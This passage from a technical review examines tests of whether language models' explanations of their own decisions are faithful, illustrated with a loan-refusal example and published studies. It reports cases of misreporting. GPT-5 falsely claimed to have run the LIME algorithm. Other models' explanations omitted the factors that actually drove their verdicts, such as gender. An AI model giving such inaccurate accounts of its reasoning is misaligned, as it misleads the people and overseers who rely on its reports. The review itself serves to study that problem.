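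### Corrupting the written reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before the verdict, the evaluator can damage the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the model writes "The debt ratio is 48%, above the limit of 40%. The credit history is short." before refusing a loan. Tamera Lanham and colleagues designed four such tests in 2023:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning off, here after the first sentence, and asks for the verdict.
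- Adding mistakes changes a step, for example from 48% to 28%, and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens replace the whole reasoning with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning and lets the model write the rest again.

The first three should change the verdict if the model relied on its reasoning, and paraphrasing should leave it unchanged.

These tests assume that the model needs the written reasoning to reach its verdict. If an application is hopeless, the model may refuse it with or without written reasoning, and the reasoning then fails three of the four tests even if it accurately describes the grounds for refusal. Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether the verdict depends on the written text from whether the text describes how the model decided. The first question makes no sense for R1 to R4, because the model wrote them after its verdict.

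The original tests only record whether the verdict changed. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous score, which is the probability of the original answer before the corruption minus its probability afterward. If the probability of "deny" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict stays the same and the reasoning fails the original test, but the continuous score is 0.35.

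### Cited concepts and their measured effects

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change whole concepts, such as a candidate's gender, instead of inserting single words. A language model lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions, each with one concept altered or removed. The model under test then answers every version 50 times.

If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) its probability after the change, the causal effect of a concept is

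causal effect = average over the changed versions of the sum over y of P′(y) × ln(P′(y) ÷ P(y))

The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, counted across the original and changed versions of the question. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities over all the concepts in the question.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and picked the second candidate, the woman, in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it picked the first candidate, now the woman, in 70% of runs. The probability of choosing the second candidate therefore fell from 74% to 30%, so the causal effect of gender was 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or 0.42. None of the explanations mentioned gender, so its implied effect was 0.

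The same calculation can be applied to the loan example. Three of the four explanations cite the debt ratio, three the credit history and one the missed payment. If the evaluator uses only the original application, the implied effects are therefore 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. If the model's decisions depend only on the debt ratio, the correlation is 0.50. A model that wrote R1 in every run would have implied effects of 1, 1 and 0, and the correlation would still be 0.50. Its explanations would agree perfectly but be no more faithful by this measure.

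A correlation calculated from so few concepts per question is unreliable. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts in the question had the same causal effect to two decimal places (0.03). An ordinary correlation is undefined when one variable is constant, but Matton and colleagues report a score of 0.45 because their statistical model also uses data from the other questions. The interval around that score runs from −0.18 to 1.

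On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide, overlapping intervals. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. These models are old, and the findings about which influences the explanations left out are more useful than the scores. In the bake-sale question, GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had evidently contributed to its caution, but its explanations never gave that as a reason.

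### How strongly an explanation supports the verdict

Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation can't support a verdict and its opposite equally well. In their example, GPT-4 gave "a lot of positive language" as a reason to consider a hotel review genuine, and gave the same reason when asked to explain why the review was fake.

Their measure, which statisticians call weight of evidence, is the change in the odds of the verdict when the model reads the explanation:

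support = ln(P(verdict | case, explanation) ÷ P(opposite | case, explanation)) − ln(P(verdict | case) ÷ P(opposite | case))

Suppose a model gives "deny" a probability of 0.80 from the application alone and 0.95 after reading R1. R1's support is ln(19) − ln(4), or 1.56. An explanation that leaves the probability at 0.80 has a support of 0, and one that lowers it to 0.70 has a support of −0.54. Zhao and Daumé treat values above 2 as consistent and values below 0 as inconsistent.

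On reviews of hotels and products, the support was negative for 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75% from Llama-2 and 86% from Mistral. Those rates may overstate the problem because the researchers had first trained the models to classify reviews from their text alone. Adding any explanation made the input unfamiliar, which could have lowered the models' confidence. The scores also depended on the format of the prompt. The rankings of explanations correlated moderately across three formats, with intervals ranging from 0.21–0.33 to 0.52–0.60.

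Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to prefer explanations with high support. To check faithfulness, they trained a second model to imitate the explaining model's verdicts from 10 or 20 examples with explanations. Its accuracy on new reviews was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher when the examples came from the model trained for support. This is decent evidence that the training made explanations more informative. However, the accuracy score is open to leakage, because the explaining model can raise it by restating its verdict in the explanation. In an example from the study, the explanation after training opens with "The review is truthful", which the earlier explanation didn't include.

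### CC-SHAP

CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced, compares the parts of the input that influenced the verdict with the parts that influenced the explanation. The calculation starts from Shapley values, a method for dividing a result fairly among the things that contributed to it. Let val(S) be the probability of the verdict when the model sees only the input tokens in the set S and the rest are masked. The Shapley value of token j is the average change in that probability when j joins a set:

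φ(j) = sum over all sets S without j of (val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)) ÷ (N × C(N−1, |S|))

Here N is the number of input tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose the application has only two parts, the debt ratio and the credit history. The probability of "deny" is 0.5 with both masked, 0.8 with only the debt ratio visible, 0.6 with only the credit history visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Showing the debt ratio adds 0.3 whether or not the credit history is visible, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Showing the credit history adds 0.1 in either case, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The two values sum to 0.4, which is the increase in probability from both parts masked to both visible.

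The second step divides each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that results for different outputs are comparable:

r(j) = φ(j) ÷ (sum over i of |φ(i)|)

The contributions to the verdict are then 0.75 and 0.25. The third step repeats the calculation for every token of the explanation and averages the results, which gives each part of the input one contribution to the explanation as a whole. The last step compares the two lists:

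CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between the contributions to the verdict and to the explanation

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If the contributions to the explanation are 0.4 and 0.6, CC-SHAP is 0.79. If they are −0.5 and 0.5, meaning that the debt ratio made the explanation's text less likely, CC-SHAP is −0.45.

The number of possible sets of tokens doubles with every added token, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample only about twice as many sets as there are tokens. One example still took around four minutes. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

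CC-SHAP measures which parts of the input an explanation draws on, but not what the explanation says about them. "The debt ratio is too high" and "the debt ratio is not too high" both draw on the debt figures, so R1 and R4 might get similar scores even though they contradict each other.

The result also depends on how one measures contributions. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced Shapley values with two faster methods, LIME and a method based on gradients, and scored 428,000 explanations of 85,000 decisions. They found that rank correlation, which compares the order of the contributions, separated explanations of the same decision better than the cosine did. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, using LIME, the average cosine was 0.08 for the worst of five explanations and 0.09 for the best, while the average rank correlation was 0.05 for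 the worst and 0.32 for the best. Random noise would also separate the best of five from the worst, so the wider spread doesn't prove that rank correlation is the better measure. The average rank correlation for the same task was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with the gradient method. Training that improved the score under one method didn't improve it under the other, and Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of what matters in an input.

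### The argument that the tests measure self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the tests they reviewed, including CC-SHAP, measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model that produced the verdict. The tests measure self-consistency, which is agreement between a model's outputs under different conditions, and don't examine that process. They think CC-SHAP comes somewhat closer to the model's inner workings because it traces how the input affects each output.

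They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use one set of parameters to reach verdicts and another to write explanations. If the second set had been trained to imitate the first, the model could pass every test even though its explanations didn't describe how it reached its verdicts. Human judges can't determine whether an explanation is faithful either, since nobody knows how billions of parameters combine to produce one answer. More recent work has accepted much of this. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) treats the existing metrics only as proxies, and *Position* (2026) describes tests of written reasoning as forms of self-consistency and suggests using them to train models.

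It would be hard to defend self-consistency as sufficient for faithfulness, and whether it is even necessary depends on the test. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava examine a test that adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and fails any reasoning that doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. They argue that this confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, because a few sentences can't include everything that affected a large network. Other metrics judged many of the failed explanations faithful, including more than half in some models. R1 could leave out a minor influence and still be a fair account of the refusal, but it would mislead the applicant if it left out the deciding one.

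Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the first broad comparison of the tests, on 11 open models and five tasks with 100 samples each. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% on the hint test to 65% on word insertion. Part of this gap exists because the hint test examined reasoning written before the answer, while word insertion examined explanations written after it. Among the tests that examined reasoning written before the answer, the range was still 1% to 58%.

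Pass rates mean different things in different tests. GPT-2 rarely changed its answer when its input or reasoning was altered, so on the same task it scored 0% on the three corruption tests, which require a new answer to pass, and 100% on the paraphrasing and hint tests, where an unchanged answer is enough. These scores give little information about its explanations.

The researchers repeated one task three times with seven of the models. Most of the tests gave quite different results each time, because the models wrote different explanations and a test's result can depend on whether a particular word appears. A single run is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness.

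CC-SHAP hardly varied between runs, because the input's contributions stayed almost the same when the wording changed. This makes the score repeatable, but it may also mean that CC-SHAP can't distinguish R1 from R3, even though they give different reasons. Admoni and colleagues found a narrow range of cosines, which supports this possibility.

Training experiments provide further evidence on whether the tests measure the same property. Sun and colleagues trained three models to do well on one corruption test at a time and then applied the others. Scores on another corruption test improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the tests all measured the same property, scores should have improved in nearly every comparison. They also used a test that removes the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes.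 Training for that test improved scores on the others more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25.

Training a model on a test can also make the test unreliable. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because those are the only words their test inserts.

### Models whose reasons are known

A test of faithfulness can be checked by applying it to explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by changing the facts available to a model. Suppose one copy of a model is falsely told that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Given a faithful and an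 unfaithful explanation, a test succeeds if it scores the faithful one higher.

They applied seven metrics to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that require several facts. In the main experiment, they put the false facts in the prompt and supplied explanations written to match them. The table gives the share of pairs on which each test succeeded. CC-SHAP has two rows because it applies to both kinds of explanation.

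| Test | Lowest of eight results | Highest of eight results | Results above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulatability | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Early answering | 0.286 | 0.752 | 2 |
| Filler tokens | 0.266 | 0.824 | 4 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 | 4 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.609 | 8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 | 5 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 | 6 |

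No metric was significantly above the 0.50 baseline across both models and all four tasks. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight of its results above 0.50 and five of them significantly so. Its highest result was only 0.609. On the questions that require several facts, no metric did significantly better than guessing.

Some results also reversed between models. On fact-checking, filler tokens scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that inconsistencies like this may come from the corrupted text. Reasoning cut off in mid-sentence is unlike the text a model normally processes, so the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

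The scores near zero look worse than they are because the formula counts a success only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher. Ties count as failures, and tests with only two or three possible scores produce many ties. Ties were practically guaranteed for word insertion because the explanations were fixed in advance. Neither explanation in a pair was likely to mention a randomly inserted word, so both would pass or fail together. Even a test that passed or failed each explanation by coin toss would score only 0.25, because half of the pairs would tie.

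Ties also complicate the comparison of binary and continuous tests. With Qwen, the continuous versions of the four corruption tests scored higher than the binary versions on every task. But a continuous score made of pure noise would almost never tie, so it would reach about 0.50. The filler-tokens test rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking, which is a real success, while the adding-mistakes test rose from 0.085 to 0.440 on the questions that require several facts, which is still no better than guessing. Counting each tie as half a success would give a fairer comparison. Continuous scores are probably still preferable, since they register a drop in probability too small to change the verdict.

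The edits also may not always have worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked them using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The explanation labelled faithful should usually have the lower perplexity. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, probably because those edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. If an edit failed, the labels may be wrong, and an accurate test would score below 0.50. CC-SHAP's 0.939 on analogies is therefore hard to interpret. Failed edits can't explain all the erratic results, though, because the results for filler tokens were just as erratic on fact-checking, where the edits seem to have worked.

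Perplexity is also an imperfect check. A low value shows that the model assigns a sentence high probability, but it doesn't prove that the model used the fact in that sentence to answer the question.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoid edits by using tasks whose output shows which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. They labelled 3,066 reasoning texts from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most metrics performed near chance, and they did worse on longer texts. The best metric ranked a faithful text above an unfaithful one with probability 0.70, and for single steps the best probability was 0.59. This evidence is stronger than the earlier study's because the labels don't depend on whether an edit succeeded. But it concerns reasoning written before an answer, so it may not apply to explanations like R1 to R4.

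A metric can find a statistically significant difference between two models and still rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several new metrics on two models that a separate criterion had already ranked. Every metric found a significant difference, but one reversed that ranking.

### Whether such tests suit language models

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of their own decisions. Most of these tests alter the input and compare the model's answers before and after. They depend on the model treating identical inputs identically and similar inputs similarly, and on each part of the input making a separate contribution. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models vary between runs, that removing a comma can change an answer, and that a model may still predict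 a text's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been deleted. Edited text may also contain patterns that a model can exploit.

The first two objections are serious for word insertion, but an evaluator can partly meet them by measuring a baseline. If the loan verdict changes in 10% of reruns of the same application and in 12% of runs after an insertion, most of the changes were not caused by the inserted word. The third objection is weaker as a criticism of the tests because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, it is a sign of an unfaithful explanation if deleting the words it cites makes no difference to the output.

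Prediction tests like that of Mayne and colleagues can avoid the problem because they need no access to the model's internals and can use real records instead of edited text. Mayne and colleagues object that Matton and colleagues miss interactions between concepts by changing only one concept at a time. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss prediction tests separately because they regard simulatability as based on faithfulness and plausibility.

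This approach handles unnatural edits better than it handles randomness. It also tests whether explanations help predict a model's verdicts rather than whether they describe how the model reaches them. The model that Parcalabescu and Frank imagine, with separate parameters for verdicts and explanations, could score perfectly on a prediction test. An applicant deciding whether to pay down debt might not care, because she could still use the explanation to predict the outcome. But a regulator who wants to know the actual basis of a refusal would have only indirect evidence.

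The positive results may not extend to open-ended behavior. Besides their specially trained explainers, Karvonen and colleagues tested two Qwen models without that training, whose explanations did not help any of five observers. But a loan application is much closer to the structured records that Mayne and colleagues used than to an open-ended conversation.

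## Whether more consistent explanations are more faithful

Logic answers part of this question before any experiment does, which is useful because the available tests of faithfulness are weak. Suppose one fixed process led to the refusal in all four loan runs. A faithful explanation describes that process, so two explanations that contradict each other can't both be faithful. The share of faithful explanations is therefore at most the share in the largest group that could all be true together:

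faithful share ≤ size of the largest compatible group ÷ N

R1, R2 and R3 form such a group, and R4 contradicts all three. So at most three of the four explanations are faithful, and if R4 is faithful, the other three aren't. All four could be unfaithful, because the model may have refused for a reason that none of them mentions, like the religious affiliation in Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues' loan experiment.

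The explanations must all be able to be true together, and checking them in pairs isn't always enough to establish this. For example, any two of the statements "Either the debt ratio or the missed payment decided it", "the debt ratio played no part" and "the missed payment played no part" can be true together, but all three can't.

Only contradictions lower this cap. Four explanations that each cited a different factor would have a factor overlap of 0 but a cap of 1. One stock sentence repeated four times would also have a cap of 1.

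### When a decision has several causes

Explanations can differ because each names a different true cause. In the earlier example with three equal grounds for refusal, explanations that each cited two of them at random had a mean Jaccard score of only 0.56, although none gave a false reason.

Low overlap does limit faithfulness if a faithful explanation has to list all the causes and nothing else. The Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, obeys the triangle inequality: the distance between two lists is never more than the sum of their distances from any third list. If the third list is the true one, averaging over all pairs of explanations gives

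mean match with the true list ≤ (1 + mean Jaccard score) ÷ 2

where the match is the Jaccard index between an explanation's list and the true list. The four loan explanations have a mean Jaccard score of 0.44, so their mean match is at most 0.72. The true list that would suit them best, the debt ratio and the credit history, gives 0.71.

Consistency doesn't guarantee a minimum level of faithfulness, since identical lists could match the true list perfectly or not at all. If a study scores faithfulness by comparing lists with a single correct one, consistent cases can get any score, but inconsistent cases can't get the highest. This alone could produce some positive correlation between consistency and faithfulness.

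### When the process varies between runs

It is reasonable to assume one fixed process if the model writes its verdict first. The application is the same each time, so the computation that leads to the verdict is nearly the same too.

A model that reasons before answering may reach the same decision for different reasons in different runs. In one run it might write that the debt ratio is too high and refuse for that reason, while in another it might judge the debt acceptable and refuse because of the credit history. R1 and R4 could each be faithful to its own run, and the cap wouldn't apply. The same is true if the model reasons in hidden text before writing a reply that starts with the verdict.

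Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite variation between runs as one objection to faithfulness tests. An applicant could still object to a lender whose grounds for refusal depend on chance, but that complaint is about the decision, not the explanation.

### Whether unfaithful explanations vary

The cap doesn't settle whether consistent explanations are usually faithful, which depends on how unfaithful explanations behave. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) proposes two opposing hypotheses. In the optimistic one, unfaithful reasoning starts from hunches that vary between runs, so a majority vote filters it out. In the pessimistic one, it starts from strong prior beliefs, so it repeats across runs and the vote amplifies it. Consistency would be a sign of faithfulness under the first hypothesis and a sign of unfaithfulness under the second.

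Mehta gave four models 100 school maths problems and sampled 1, 5 or 20 solutions to each. Mehta counted reasoning as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when asked for the answer alone. With 1, 5 and 20 samples, the faithful share was 0.54, 0.51 and 0.50 for GPT-5.2, and 0.27, 0.89 and 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

These results don't show which hypothesis is right. The score is an average over independently sampled solutions, so the number of samples shouldn't affect its expected value. Something else must have changed for Claude. Its reported accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with exactly 100 problems, so some responses may be missing. The test is also biased towards inconsistency, because widely scattered answers will mostly differ from any single answer given without reasoning. Finally, the study compared answers and didn't measure whether the explanations agreed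 with each other.

### Evidence from averages over datasets

Tanneru and colleagues provide the main early evidence for a link between consistency and faithfulness. They took 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of maths word problems and two of common-sense reasoning. Older GPT models explained their answers with either a ranked list of important words or numbered reasoning steps. Tanneru and colleagues then scored consistency across paraphrases and repeated samples, as described earlier.

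The study defines the "uncertainty" of an explanation as its mean agreement with the other explanations, so higher "uncertainty" means a more consistent explanation. The results section uses the term "confidence" for the same number. The finding that confident explanations tend to be more faithful therefore means that more consistent explanations tend to be more faithful.

For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, consistency rose with faithfulness for the word lists, and on four of the five datasets for the reasoning steps. But each dataset contributes only one point, its average, so "four of five" presumably means that four points rise together and the fifth doesn't fit the trend. If the datasets were ordered at random, at least four would rise together in 17 of the 120 possible orders, or 14% of the time. A correlation across datasets also doesn't imply that consistency and faithfulness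 are related across individual cases, because maths and common-sense questions differ in many other ways.

Another problem with the word-list result is that the faithfulness score also depends on consistency. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the listed words in the question with synonyms, asked for a new list, and checked whether the synonyms appeared in the expected positions. They scored this with the same rank-agreement formula they used for consistency. If each position in a model's list stays the same in only 60% of reruns, both scores will be about 0.6, however well the model handles synonyms.

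The synonym test also never uses the model's answer. If a model listed the words for debt, credit history and payments in every refusal, and listed their synonyms after the swap, it would score 1 on both measures regardless of why it refused. The test is therefore a kind of paraphrase test, which measures consistency, so we would expect its scores to correlate with those of another consistency measure.

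The evidence from reasoning steps is better, because its faithfulness measure is early answering, applied after each step, which doesn't use the agreement formula.

### Five metrics on the same questions

In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing cases. They collected ten responses to each question from five models, computed five consistency metrics, and compared them with the same early-answering measure. They used two datasets, one of yes-or-no questions and one of school maths problems.

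One metric uses step agreement, another uses embeddings, a third uses entailment between explanations, and a fourth uses the raw scores of an entailment classifier. For the fifth, the model breaks a question into sub-questions, answers them and links the answers into a graph. The metric then uses the edit distance between graphs.

The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 20 questions and correlated the sets' uncertainty with their faithfulness. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means more consistent explanations were more faithful. Each row covers ten results, one for each pair of model and dataset.

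| Metric | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Results above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step agreement | −0.08 | 0.40 | 7 |
| Embeddings | −0.56 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Entailment | −0.68 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Entailment classifier's raw scores | −0.56 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Reasoning graphs | −0.12 | 0.43 | 8 |

Whether more consistent explanations are more faithful depends on the consistency metric. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 on the maths problems, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.40 with step agreement and −0.68 with entailment. An evaluator who used only one of these metrics would confidently reach the opposite conclusion from an evaluator who used the other.

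The two metrics with mostly positive results also have problems. Step agreement comes from Tanneru and colleagues, whose "uncertainty" score actually measures agreement. If Da and colleagues used that formula unchanged, the signs in the first row should be reversed. The graph metric uses the variance of the distances between graphs instead of their mean, so ten graphs that all differed from one another by the same large amount could count as certain. The 1,000 sets also reuse the same questions, which makes the correlations look more precise than they are.

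### Difficulty as a common cause

Easy questions may explain some of the negative correlations. A model tends to solve an easy problem the same way each time, and it can often give the answer after the first step. Its reasoning is therefore consistent but scores as unfaithful on the early-answering metric.

Difficulty can also create a positive correlation between consistency and faithfulness. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning texts from four models as faithful or unfaithful, using signs such as skipped steps and selective explanation. The experts judged 605 of the 790 texts with correct answers faithful (77%), but only 189 of the 393 with wrong answers (48%). A consistency score that only separated right answers from wrong ones would correlate at 0.29 with these labels.

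That is as large as most of the positive correlations in Da and colleagues' study. The labels are imperfect, since experts can't see inside a model and a wrong answer may make the model's reasoning look worse. But in a study that uses labels like these and ignores difficulty, an effect of difficulty could easily look like a link between consistency and faithfulness.

Tanneru and colleagues report that correct answers came with more consistent reasoning on average, but the strength of this relationship varied by model. The difference was statistically significant in four of ten comparisons for InstructGPT and in none for GPT-3.5.

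Pooling explanation methods creates a similar problem. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME explanations, and the ratings correlated strongly with the explanations' stability. The study notes that SHAP scored higher than LIME on both, which may account for part of the correlation. The pooled correlation could be high even if stability and faithfulness were unrelated within each method.

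### Necessity and sufficiency

Pawar and colleagues measured faithfulness by changing the inputs. They tested eight models on the advisor and monitoring tasks described earlier, with 100 cases each, and computed two scores for each factor:

necessity = responses with a new verdict after changing the factor ÷ valid responses

sufficiency = responses with the original verdict after removing the other factors ÷ valid responses

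Each score comes from three trials at a temperature of 0. In advisor recommendation, the researchers changed a factor by replacing it with the most different permitted value, and removed the others by marking the remaining 17 fields as unknown. In prompt monitoring, they deleted pieces of text and counted a change of one point on the five-point risk scale as a new verdict.

Necessity and sufficiency scores can disagree completely. Suppose a lender's model refuses any applicant with a high debt ratio or a short credit history. If an applicant has both, fixing only one wouldn't change the decision, so each factor has a necessity of 0. Either factor is enough for refusal, so each has a sufficiency of 1. R1 would therefore get the lowest score for necessity and the highest for sufficiency.

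| Measure, averaged over models | Advisor recommendation | Prompt monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Uncited factor outscores the weakest cited one, necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Uncited factor outscores the weakest cited one, sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The rank correlations compare the order in which the model listed its three factors with the order of their scores. Random orders would average 0, so the lists contain some information about the scores, though not much. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.014 to 0.755.

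The last two rows show how often a model left out a factor that scored higher than one it cited. In advisor recommendation, the models did this far less often than random selection would. Three fields picked at random would almost always leave out a higher-scoring one, because only one of the 816 possible lists contains the top three. The monitoring rates are lower partly because each prompt contained at most four risks, which usually left no more than one or two uncited.

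Noise probably inflates these rates. With three trials, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the comparison is between the highest score among up to 15 uncited factors and the lowest among three cited ones. Suppose a model always cites the right three factors, each with a true necessity of 0.7, and the other 15 each have a true necessity of 0.3. If the trials were independent, an uncited factor would still outscore the weakest cited one in 66% of responses, which is more than the study found. Trials at a temperature of 0 agree more than independent ones would, so the real inflation is smaller, but the 57.6% still shouldn't be read as the share of explanations that missed something important.

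Explanations look much more faithful when averaged over many cases than when judged individually. Across the 18 advisor fields, the correlation between how often models cited a field and its average necessity was 0.903. The models mostly cite the fields that tend to matter, but are less accurate about which ones mattered for a particular client.

### Repeated lists that miss strong factors

Pawar and colleagues chose a prompt with fixed factor names because it made the lists much more repeatable. They state that repeatability is not evidence of faithfulness, since a model can return the same ranking every time while its verdict depends more on other factors. The model can write a list without checking which factors changed its verdict. If it has learned that investible assets and financial goals are the usual reasons for choosing an advisor, it can cite them in every run, even for a client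 whose age decided the match.

In advisor recommendation, GPT-5.4's four reasoning settings produced lists of factors that overlapped heavily, with shared factors in nearly the same order. But the share of responses that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% as reasoning effort rose. Similar lists can differ in faithfulness because the verdicts behind them may depend on different things.

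In a smaller test, the researchers tried four prompts that told the model how to construct or check its explanation. One used self-consistency ensembling, which combines several attempts. None reliably improved the match with necessity. This is weak evidence that making explanations more consistent doesn't by itself make them more faithful.

The study measured stability while choosing the prompt and faithfulness in the main experiment, and it didn't correlate the two case by case. It therefore shows that repeatable lists can be unfaithful, but not whether the least repeatable lists are unfaithful more often.

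### Stability across prompts

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, measured both properties on another task, entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B made these decisions on ten datasets and gave every field, or every word, an importance score.

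To measure stability, the researchers used three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting rankings. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked features in stages, from 10% to 90% of the total, and calculated the area under the model's accuracy curve. If a ranking is faithful, accuracy drops sharply in the early stages, so a smaller area is better.

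Consistency, measured by Kendall's τ, was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also gave the most faithful importance scores. This would be expected if more consistent explanations were more faithful, but with only three models, the same model would rank first on both measures a third of the time by chance.

Differences between the prompts also hint that less faithful explanations vary more. For GPT-5 and Llama, the rankings from the step-by-step prompt and the prompt with worked examples agreed more consistently with each other than with those from the plain prompt. Both were also significantly more faithful than the plain prompt's rankings at the level of fields.

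Counterfactual explanations gave the opposite result. The researchers also asked each model for a counterfactual, an edited pair of records that would reverse its decision, and checked whether the decision did reverse. Claude's counterfactuals generally agreed least across prompts, but they reversed the decision more often than those of the other models. Many different edits can reverse one decision, so correct counterfactuals need not resemble one another.

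Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had computed their importance scores. Claude described the same rule of thumb in all 20 responses. GPT-5 usually claimed, falsely, to have run the LIME algorithm, and sometimes admitted that its numbers were placeholders. Yet GPT-5's scores were more faithful, so how consistently a model described its method was a poor guide to how faithful its scores were.

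The areas for fields were 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own explanations and below 0.1 for external methods, which change the input many times and observe the model's decisions. Even the external methods weren't always self-consistent. When one of them ranked fields directly and then by the average score of their words, τ between the two rankings averaged only 0.15 for GPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. Two rankings of the same decision can therefore both do well on a removal test and still differ considerably.

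Agreement between explanations did prove useful as a filter. The researchers' method, ELLMER, takes the features that appear most often across the three prompts' explanations and runs the token-intensive tests only on those. When the features are words, it starts with five. ELLMER was nearly as faithful as the full search and used one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens, so the features on which the explanations agreed evidently included many of the influential ones. The study did not compare these features with ones that only one explanation cited, so it does not show how much the agreement itself contributed.

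The correctness of Claude's decisions also makes this study's results harder to interpret. With two of the prompts, the area under the curve for Claude's explanations was about 0.47 smaller when its decision was correct. But the accuracy of a set of wrong decisions starts at zero, and removing the feature that caused the errors can only raise it. If the researchers used the same curve for both groups, the test penalises faithful explanations of wrong decisions.

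### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would measure consistency and faithfulness separately for each case, and compare cases of similar difficulty. Suppose an evaluator has 200 loan applications with ten fields each, and runs the model ten times on each application. In each run, the model writes its verdict first, then names exactly three fields from a fixed list and explains them in no more than 50 words. The fixed number of reasons and the word limit keep length from affecting the scores, and the evaluator can apply every metric to the same texts.

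Faithfulness has to come from separate runs, so that chance variation in the explanations can't affect both measures as it did in the synonym test. The evaluator changes each field in turn, collects 20 verdicts for each change, and reruns the original application 20 times as a baseline. The influence of a field is then

influence = share of new verdicts after the change − share of new verdicts in the baseline runs

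and the faithfulness of an explanation is the average influence of its three cited fields minus the average influence of the other seven. This takes 44,000 verdicts, but each is short, because the evaluator can stop the model as soon as it has written "deny" or "approve".

In some cases, the model would still refuse after any single change, so there would be no influence to measure. For these, the evaluator could use the change in the probability of "deny", if the model's provider reports that probability, or keep one field and mask the rest, as in a sufficiency test.

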